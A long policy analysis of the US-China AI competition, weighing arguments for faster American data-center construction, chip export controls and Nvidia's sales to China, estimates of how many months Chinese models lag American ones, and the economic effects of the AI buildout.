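The conclusion is that the United States should build data centers faster. Advocates seldom state all five premises, and many cite a Chinese programme and go straight to the conclusion.

The intermediate steps of the argument are open to doubt. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind American ones, which is a small gap compared with the gap in capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* points out that the countries with the leading models won't necessarily gain the most economically.

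### Who makes the argument

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, presents AI as a race for "global dominance". In its preface, President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. The plan predicts in its opening lines, which Asia Times quotes, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. In its infrastructure chapter, the plan contrasts stagnant American energy capacity with China's fast-growing grid.

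Two days before the plan came out, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) made a more detailed case. The company expected to need a 2 GW data center to develop a single advanced model in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. It estimated that all leading American developers together would need 20 to 25 GW for training by 2028, and at least as much for inference. It thought the country needed a total of 50 GW to keep its lead.

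OpenAI was using the phrase "electron gap" by September 2025, in *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025). The following month its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, focused a submission to the White House's science office on the gap. Lehane (2025) compared the 429 GW of generating capacity that China added in 2024 with the 51 GW added in the United States, and asked for a national target of 100 GW a year. In a separate submission on science, OpenAI warned that a shortage of computing would mean that breakthroughs went to countries that can expand faster.

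The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, advises it on the subject. Mike Kuiken, now the vice chair, said in May 2025 that he assumed China's "best is behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times (2025). In September 2026, after a trip to China, he warned that Beijing was building AI infrastructure quickly, though he also discussed the advantages the United States still has. The Commission's November report was less alarming about computing power, finding that the gap was still significant, mainly because of American export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*.

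The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued in a 2026 report that chip supplies will determine whether China can achieve lasting leadership in AI. Other House Republicans have opened inquiries into foreign influence on campaigns against data centers, as the Heritage Foundation's *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* reports with approval.

The Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* goes further, claiming that every server farm America doesn't build is one that China gets to build first. But Chinese companies are short of chips, and a cancelled project in Texas wouldn't give them any, because its Nvidia chips would go to other American companies or to buyers in allied countries.

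### How far China is closing the gap

China's government is mobilising, but it has goals besides closing the gap in capacity. It did not let in the Nvidia H200s stored in Hong Kong, as it would have if it cared only about catching up. In 2025 Asia Times described Beijing as scaling back a once-frenzied data center boom, and Xi Jinping was still warning against disorderly expansion in October 2026.

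The claim that China will soon reach the American level is much weaker. In Epoch AI's central estimate, Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed that Huawei would make twice as many chips as the highest public estimates, and still found that its output relative to Nvidia's would fall from about 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027. The two estimates are similar, but they aren't fully independent because both rely on the companies' published specifications.

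Even China's official target for 2030 is below what the five largest American hyperscalers already owned at the end of 2025.

Kuiken's hidden reserve could narrow the gap, but it would have to be enormous to close it. China is more likely to catch up through a breakthrough in chip-making or a large and lasting supply of foreign chips.

### Four policies from one fear

People who worry about Chinese progress in AI recommend very different policies, depending on what they think limits it.

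| Policy | Main advocates | What they assume about China |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and more power | White House, OpenAI, Anthropic | Its electricity and building speed will turn into AI capacity |
| Public finance | OpenAI | Its state support gives it an edge in materials and equipment |
| Tighter chip controls | House Select Committee, Anthropic | It can't make enough good chips for itself |
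| Chip sales to China | Nvidia | It will develop its own chips faster if it can't buy American ones |

The case for more power is strong even without competition from China, because new AI chips could use much of the electricity supply that American developers are adding. OpenAI's target of 100 GW a year is not far above the 86 GW, including batteries, that developers planned to add in 2026.

Public finance is harder to justify. Lehane asked for the chip-factory tax credit to cover AI servers and data centers too. At the current rate of 35%, every $100 billion of eligible spending would cost the government $35 billion, almost as much as all the grants in the CHIPS Act. Amazon and its rivals are already building without that help. Lehane also proposed grants, loans and a strategic reserve of copper, aluminium and rare earths. He has a better case there, because China dominates some of these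 markets and a shortage of transformers can delay a data center no matter who pays for it.

Strider Technologies, a business intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, recommended more government coordination in May 2025. Their report on Chinese data centers called for a "whole-of-nation response", according to George Washington University.

The House Select Committee concentrates on chips and the machines that make them. China spent $38 billion on foreign chip-making equipment and services in 2024. Its share of ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet machines, the older lithography equipment SMIC depends on, rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. The MATCH Act, one of six bills the committee supports, would restrict such equipment across all of China instead of factory by factory, and would stop foreign engineers from servicing it in advanced chip plants.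 Another, the SCALE Act, would tie chip exports to what China can mass-produce itself.

The committee's findings are a stronger argument for export controls than for a faster US build-out. If China couldn't have a competitive AI industry without Western supplies, as the committee argues, cutting off those supplies would protect the American lead more directly than building more data centers in the US. Controls also have limits. *Two Loops*, Luong's paper for the Review Commission, argues that China could still build advantages from the data its factories produce, because open models take less computing power to use.

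A company can support more than one of these policies. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomes faster permits and also asks for strict export controls.

### The dispute over selling chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also warns of a Chinese lead but wants to sell China more chips. In written remarks to two House committees on 1 December 2026, he said the United States must not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China" as it had with 5G mobile networks, according to International Business Times UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*. He argues that a ban gives Huawei a protected home market where it can improve its chips and set its own technical standards before competing abroad. He expects Chinese companies to keep depending on American technology if they can buy Nvidia's chips.

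Huang accepts that national security should set limits on sales. He also thinks Americans should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than anyone else.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts nearly the opposite. He wrote in January 2026 that selling chips to China would help the country's own chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). The House Select Committee quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, as saying, "The purpose of importing is to catch up better." The committee believes China gives simpler work to domestic chips and uses H200s to keep its best models competitive until it can make better chips.

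Huang's claim about Huawei is doubtful in the short term. Shortages of manufacturing capacity and memory limit Huawei's output, so a ban mostly sends it customers it can't supply. Over time, higher prices could pay for expansion. But China's drive for self-reliance predates the ban. It dates from the Made in China 2025 programme of 2015, seven years before the first US controls on AI chips.

A bigger problem with his claim about dependence is that American permission to sell can't make Chinese companies dependent if their own government won't let them buy, as happened with most of the licensed H200s.

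Beijing's refusal has also made some warnings about sales look exaggerated. McGuire modelled exports of 3 million H200s in 2026, more computing power than China could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029. The larger deliveries to the mainland by early November came to only 1 to 2% of that number. McGuire had also judged that China was almost certainly refusing the weaker H20 to bargain for better chips, but when the United States offered better ones, Beijing blocked most of them too. The danger remains because China could admit the chips in Hong Kong at any time.

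The committee also objects that each H200 sold to China uses memory and packaging that American data centers need. This objection holds while both are scarce, although the export rules already limit how many chips Nvidia can divert to China.

Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. Customers with headquarters in China provided $7.9 billion of its revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026, about 8% of the total, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Lawmakers also questioned Huang about his relationship with a Chinese executive who, US officials say, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Huang said he didn't believe the relationship had compromised national security. Supporters of stricter controls have cited the scandal, as Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) reports, but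 it is weak evidence about the effects of chip sales, and his testimony on smuggling is more relevant. Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had ended up in China illegally, which he had previously denied, according to Representative Gregory Meeks in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group describes American policy as caught between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and expects a middle course. It treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, as central to the debate. If that process is close, even one year of large chip sales could matter a great deal, because a small advantage in computing could grow quickly.

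### Interested parties and unbuilt capacity

Most of those making these arguments would benefit if the government accepted them. In its submission, OpenAI described its Stargate programme, with nearly 7 GW of planned sites, and requested tax credits and faster permits. Anthropic needs very large sites, and chip controls weaken its Chinese competitors. The Review Commission also has a particular role, since Congress set it up to look for security risks. Denis Simon, who studies Chinese technology, said Beijing regards the commission as a policy actor rather than a neutral fact-finder, according to the Chinese news site Guancha.

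These interests don't make the claims false. AI companies know their own power needs better than most outsiders do, and Morgan Stanley also forecasts a large American power shortage. The claim that China will overtake the United States in computing has much less independent support.

Some advocates also treat planned Chinese data centers as if they were already operating. An opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2026) contrasts American hesitation with a nearly $300 billion network that Beijing was "reportedly considering". That plan was only a draft, and its five-year total is about 40% of what four American companies plan to invest in 2026.

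Anthropic made a different mistake when it described China's 400 GW of new power capacity as "energy infrastructure for AI". Those power plants supply homes, factories and electric cars, and internet data services use only about 1% of China's electricity. OpenAI's "electron gap" has the same weakness, because it compares two national grids, which is a poor measure of how much AI either country can run.

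One reason to consider China's planned data centers is that new power plants and grid connections take years, so the United States can't wait until the Chinese centers are running before it responds. Another is that China nearly met its 2025 computing target a year early. But a fair comparison would set Chinese plans against American ones. OpenAI alone had committed to 10 GW of Stargate sites, while it was using about 1.9 GW of computing at the end of 2025.

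People also use the argument against opponents in local disputes over data centers. The Heritage Foundation argues that people linked to the Chinese Communist Party have amplified American opposition to data centers. Foreign accounts may well do this, but residents' complaints about noise, water and electricity bills can be true whoever repeats them. In Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, one critic warns that national security loses its meaning if people invoke it for everything to do with China. Kyle Chan of Brookings takes a middle view. He told Congress that China is competing in several AI races at once and that the government should support data centers, but also export controls and open-source models.

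### The Chinese version of the argument

Chinese writers make a similar case for a Chinese lead. In his October 2026 article in the Party journal *Qiushi*, the network scientist Liu Yunjie called computing power "a matter of national security", in Ginger River's translation, and warned that a shortage would hold back AI, manufacturing and national defence. He wrote that China faces a foreign "technology blockade" and needs a computing network it can build and control itself. His goal is a leading position for China in international competition.

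Liu proposes a different remedy, which is to put better networks first. He reasoned that having a lot of capacity doesn't guarantee using it well, and that China can't copy the West's reliance on advanced chips.

Each country can therefore cite the other's actions as a reason for its own. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to feel safer make another feel less safe and prompt it to respond. Liu points to computing programmes in the United States, the European Union and Japan. In August 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argued that China treats data as a strategic asset and recommended that the United States consider a national data strategy. Guancha mockingly summed up the Commission's message in the headline "China has all the advantages, so we have to do it too". By November, China was proposing rules,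 similar to American chip controls, to restrict exports of its most advanced AI models, according to a Commission bulletin.

American restraint wouldn't necessarily slow China down. Beijing adopted a national AI strategy in 2017, well before the current American boom, and Alibaba and ByteDance have customers to serve whatever the United States does. For now, the supply of chips also limits how quickly China can respond to American data centers. Export controls probably provoke a stronger reaction than the data centers do, because the controls give Beijing a direct reason to spend more on chip factories.

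### Whether racing is worth the cost

People who fear a Chinese lead usually give political reasons. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* warns that if the United States and its allies lose, AI could become more a tool of autocratic control than of individual freedom. The House Select Committee says Beijing wants to use AI to strengthen its military and resist foreign pressure.

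A person can accept all of this and still doubt that racing is worthwhile. The alternative to building as fast as possible isn't necessarily a Chinese lead. It may be a smaller American one. What matters is how much faster building reduces the risk, which a simple inequality can express:

p × H > C + r × A

Here p is the reduction in the probability of a Chinese lead, and H is the harm such a lead would do. C is the ordinary cost of building faster, including higher electricity bills and wasted investment. Racing may also encourage companies to release AI systems they can't control, raising the probability of a serious accident by r, and A is the harm that accident would do.

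If faster building cut the chance of a Chinese lead from 5% to 4%, p would be 0.01. Even with no added risk of accidents, racing would then pass the test only if a Chinese lead were more than 100 times as harmful as the ordinary cost. If an accident would be as harmful as a Chinese lead, racing would fail the test whenever it raised the chance of an accident by one percentage point or more.

These numbers are only illustrative. Supporters of racing can reply that the harm would be vast and perhaps permanent, so even a small reduction in risk justifies large sacrifices. They may also expect a larger reduction, especially if they think AI will soon speed up its own development. But faster building can remove less risk when the evidence that China is about to catch up is weaker.

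### Leading without building at full speed

Arguing that the United States should lead is different from arguing that it should build as fast as possible. The White House's plan describes America as already the global leader in data center construction, computing hardware and AI models. Keeping that lead may require far less growth than the maximum possible.

The calculation below starts with the 14 million H100e that the five largest American hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025. It adds none, half or all of the 16.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips likely to go to American sites in 2026. China's official total was 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025 and, at its recent growth rate, should reach about 3 million by the end of 2026.

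| American additions in 2026 | American stock at year-end | Ratio to China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 million H100e | 5 to 1 |
| Half | 22 million H100e | 7 to 1 |
| All | 31 million H100e | 10 to 1 |

At the end of 2025 the ratio was about 9 to 1, so building at half speed would have reduced the lead only modestly. The comparison is rough because the hyperscalers keep some of their chips abroad and the sum excludes other American owners. It also leaves out customer demand, the main commercial reason to build. Slower construction would leave some customers without the capacity they want.

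A country can build data centers quickly while developing its most powerful models more slowly. Companies can use the extra capacity to serve customers or do safety research. In November 2026, two of the companies that had called for faster construction proposed limits on model development.

On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). Smaller-scale research would continue. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

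If Chinese developers are six months behind, a complete six-week halt in American AI development would shrink the US lead by about a quarter. Anthropic's delay will shrink it far less, because the company's other research continues and its American competitors haven't stopped. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay therefore gives China little chance to catch up and the world little extra time to prepare.

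OpenAI's proposal would involve more companies. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, suggested that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in November. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

The labs would first have to agree on how to measure a model's ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Still,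 he offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

Critics of pacing can reply that DeepSeek and Alibaba would keep working while American labs waited. But the House Select Committee accuses Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. If they can do that, each American advance also helps China, and Anthropic could protect the lead better by spending time on security than by training its next model six weeks sooner.

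## Whether more compute gives better AI

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China, but most recent estimates put the best Chinese models only six to eight months behind the best American ones. More compute produces better AI, though the gain is much less than proportional and depends on which company has the chips and how it uses them.

### Experiments, training and users

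An AI developer needs compute to run experiments, to train the models it releases and to serve users. If chips reach 40% of their rated 16-bit speed in practice, the 1.7 million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could finish a leading model's final training run, on Ostrovsky's figure of 10^26 calculations, in less than two days:

10^26 ÷ (1.7 million × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 150,000 seconds

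In reality a company uses some of its chips for weeks and keeps the rest for experiments and customers.

On the same assumptions, the 2.6 million H100e in China's official total could do about 300 such runs a year. That is enough compute to train leading models, but Alibaba, ByteDance, the state carriers and many others share it. The 16,000 Huawei chips that DeepSeek reportedly got would need seven months to a year for a single run. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, but a lab that needs months for one large run can't test many ideas at full scale.

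Having many chips doesn't guarantee a good model. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), published in the newsletter Second Thoughts, only five companies have been able to spend enough to develop a leading model, and three of them had little to show for it by mid-2026. One was Meta, whose AI lab had the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, as much as Epoch AI counted for all Chinese companies together.

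### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones by finding when an American model first reached a Chinese model's current score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, so it was about eight months behind. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged seven months between 2023 and late 2025.

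The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 at 800 on a scale derived from θ, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. With that gap, DeepSeek V4 would solve about 7% of tasks that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving.

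The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 about two months behind, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. On one published set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found the same pattern across Chinese models, according to *China is having another AI moment*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times. He suggests that Chinese labs tailor their training to the tests, perhaps unintentionally. But that doesn't explain every good Chinese result, because Z.ai's GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5 on a new test of office work that it couldn't have trained for.

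Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, prompted the strongest claims that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a comparison of website coding. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was far behind them in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

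Two other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones on cyber skills alone. One is from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the other is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In both, the best open-weight model was Chinese. CAISI's separate *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

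| Source | What it compares | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023–25 | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 |
| Hindustan Times | Chinese models before GLM-5.2, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Hindustan Times | The same models, private tests | 8 to 10 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber only | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 |

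The gap may have grown since the summer. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article warns of a lag of up to nine months but gives no source or method for that figure.

A shorter lag in months can also come with a larger gap in ability. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of only four months in 2026, but by 8 points on the capabilities index. At the average pace since September 2024, which it puts at 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months.

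All these estimates use models that outsiders can test, so they exclude models that companies have only internally. A commenter on the forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* points out that Anthropic had its Mythos model internally in February 2026, about two months before UK AISI reported its results. The commenter guesses that Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 within about two weeks of finishing it. If those delays are typical, the true lag is nearer eight to ten months, but this is one example from an informal source.

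### Turning a hardware gap into months

Effective compute is hardware capacity multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that run on it. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* defines a gain in algorithmic efficiency as a cut in the compute needed to train a particular capability. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used 61 times less training compute than a translation system from three years earlier and translated better.

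Efficiency gains let a country with less hardware reach the same result later. If the leader has G times as much hardware and efficiency rises g-fold a year, the follower's lag in months is

12 × ln G / ln g

Epoch AI's shares of 72% and 10% make G equal to 7.2. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a G of 7.2 corresponds to a lag of 13 months.

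Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. This faster rate would shorten the lag to about nine months, but it is a weaker guide to training because it measures the cost of running a finished model and partly reflects cheaper chips.

Both calculations leave out the growth of American hardware. A Chinese developer that is nine months behind only has to match what American developers could do then, when they had fewer chips. The world's rated capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If American capacity grew at the same rate, effective compute rose 6 × 2.6 = 15.6-fold a year, and the lag is again about nine months.

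| Yearly gain | Gap of 4 to 1 | Gap of 7.2 to 1 | Gap of 14 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, 6-fold | 9 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| Cost of a given score, 13-fold | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Efficiency and hardware together, 15.6-fold | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |

The last column uses the gap in ownership, so it probably overstates the lag.

### Why the observed lag is a little shorter

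The calculation's central estimate of the lag is nine months, slightly longer than the measured six to eight. The calculation is rough, and unreleased American models could account for the whole difference. Several other factors also affect the lag.

The calculation already assumes that Chinese developers get every new method as soon as Americans do, so their ability to copy published methods doesn't explain why they do better than it predicts. If they had to wait six months for each method, the predicted lag would be longer.

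In distillation, a developer sends a rival's stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can save some of the time and work needed to find out how to produce good answers. Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

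It is uncertain how much Moonshot's alleged use of American models helped it build Kimi K3. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reported the White House's allegation that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable model to create K3. Moonshot had already told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. Fable 5 came out in June and K3 in mid-July, so Fable could have helped only in the last stages of training. Moonshot could have used earlier American models for longer.

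The 7.2 to 1 ratio excludes chips rented abroad, which also narrow the hardware gap. If they reduced the ratio to 4 to 1, the calculated lag would fall to about six months.

Extra compute brings diminishing returns when a developer uses it badly. Epoch AI estimated the compute figures below and calls those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | ECI score |
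|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 138.5 |

DeepSeek matched Grok 3's score six months later with about a hundredth of the compute. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, six months of progress would explain only a factor of 2.4. But OpenAI's small open model did about as well as DeepSeek's in the same month with similar compute, so the gap probably reflects xAI's inefficiency more than any special Chinese skill. GPT-5 also beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute.

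Developers with more hardware also gain more from some new methods. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the transformer's advantage over the design it replaced grows with the size of the training run. Multiplying hardware by a single efficiency figure therefore understates the disadvantage of a lab limited to small runs.

### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

In his December 2026 reply to OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities, but he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

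His first claim fits what is known about training runs. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 in 2023. A leading model's training compute may therefore have grown less than fivefold in three years, while a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would multiply effective compute by 216 in that time.

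Kaplan also compared models' scores with their pretraining loss, a form of perplexity in which lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, and o3 scored 149 with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. The difference in scores came mainly from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

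Pretraining still matters. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki links losses below 0.8 with major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing that nearly all its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from steps after pretraining, but that pretraining has since improved a lot (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

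Kaplan's two statements are compatible because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. They train small models with and without a new idea, then repeat the test on larger models to see whether the gain lasts. Most ideas fail. A lab with ten times as many chips can test more ideas at once, even if its final training run is no larger than a rival's. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, because the model has to attempt many tasks to learn from the results.

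Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. There is some evidence that this has begun. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI's own research work. METR's range for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times.

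### Chinese developers on the shortage

Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. It prefers to rent compute abroad. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that if Moonshot lost all of that access, capacity in China couldn't make up the shortfall and the gap between releases could grow to a year or more. The person said Kimi K4 might then be delayed until the middle of 2027.

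If Moonshot released models less often, its average lag would grow even if each new model came as close to the American frontier as K3 did, because American developers keep improving their models between its releases. Releasing a model every twelve months instead of every six would add three months to its average lag and six months to its lag just before each release.

This is a worst case, since the new US rental rule requires licences but doesn't ban rentals outright. Moonshot is looking for compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chip makers about training on their processors. It has also dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

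Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed that date, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The rental rule could delay the model until 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters and, according to the company, performs like a model three or four times its size. This efficiency helps a company short of chips, but American developers can adopt similar designs and run them on more hardware.

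According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the limits on distillation to slow smaller updates first and the limits on rentals to affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. He thinks the gap between Chinese and American models will widen in the near term. Paul Triolo thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

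The shortage already affects users. After releasing Kimi K2 in 2025, Moonshot publicly admitted that the service was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Open-weight releases help, because other companies can run the models on their own chips. But some Chinese models need more computation for the same work. Hindustan Times describes one comparison in which a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens as an OpenAI model to get about the same result.

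### What a larger lead buys

A lead in capacity gives the leader some extra time and lets it serve many more users. If effective compute rises 15.6-fold a year, each doubling of the hardware ratio adds only about three months to the follower's lag. Widening the ratio from 7:1 to 14:1 would take an enormous number of chips and add the same three months as widening it from 2:1 to 4:1.

With the same model, a country with seven times as much computing capacity can serve seven times as many users, each making the same number of requests, or give each request seven times as much computation. If AI agents do more of the research, a lab can also use the extra capacity to run more of them, and each extra chip could then gain the lab more time than it does now.

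## Whether capacity brings economic advantage

A data center can help an economy while companies build it, when they sell AI services from it, and when customers use those services to get more done. These gains can go to different countries. An American company can fill a data center in Malaysia with chips made in Taiwan and rent them to a Chinese developer, whose model then saves time at an office in Germany.

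### What construction adds to GDP

American investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking equipment reached 1.4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That figure includes ordinary computing as well as AI. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, Juniewicz (2026) puts the total at 1.5% and attributes about 0.8% of GDP to AI. Juniewicz extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending to the present and counts all spending above it as AI, so a rush to replace office computers would also raise the AI share.

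Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending and subtracting imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

When an American company buys a server made in Taiwan, the purchase adds to US GDP as investment, but an equal amount is subtracted as an import because GDP counts only domestic production. The company can use the server for years, but most of the income from manufacturing it goes abroad.

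*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, estimates how much the AI buildout adds to GDP after subtracting imports. The table uses the note's figures as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

| Effect on annualised GDP growth | Fourth quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment before imports | 0.75 points | 1.18 points |
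| Net imports of computers and parts | –0.61 points | –0.45 points |
| AI investment after imports | 0.14 points | 0.73 points |
| Left from each $100 of investment | $19 | $62 |

In the first quarter of 2026, imports made up 38% of US spending on data centers and their equipment. At that share, an extra $100 of spending would raise American GDP by $62. At the previous quarter's share of 81%, it would raise GDP by only $19. The share varies so much because imports rise sharply in some quarters. Even after subtracting imports, AI investment provided about a third of US economic growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%.

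The US share of world imports of AI hardware (servers, GPUs and related parts) rose from 24% in January 2022 to 49% in July 2025, based on data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*. The combined share of China and Hong Kong fell from 30% to 19%. These customs categories also include some ordinary computers.

AI investment adds to GDP growth only while that investment keeps rising. If it goes from 1% to 2% of GDP in a year, it adds about one percentage point to that year's growth, before subtracting imports. If it then stays at that level, it adds nothing to growth the following year.

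Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) projects that Chinese AI investment will double this year to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), about 17% of the American total. A larger share of this spending probably stays in the country, since Chinese companies make most of the chips that China is adding. But Huawei's hardware costs more than Nvidia's for the same rated speed, so each yuan may buy less computing power even if it adds more to GDP.

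### Who earns money from AI

Epoch AI estimates that the combined AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies is about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. The figures for each company come from 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, a Chinese summary of Epoch AI's report.

| Company | Annualised AI revenue, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
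| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
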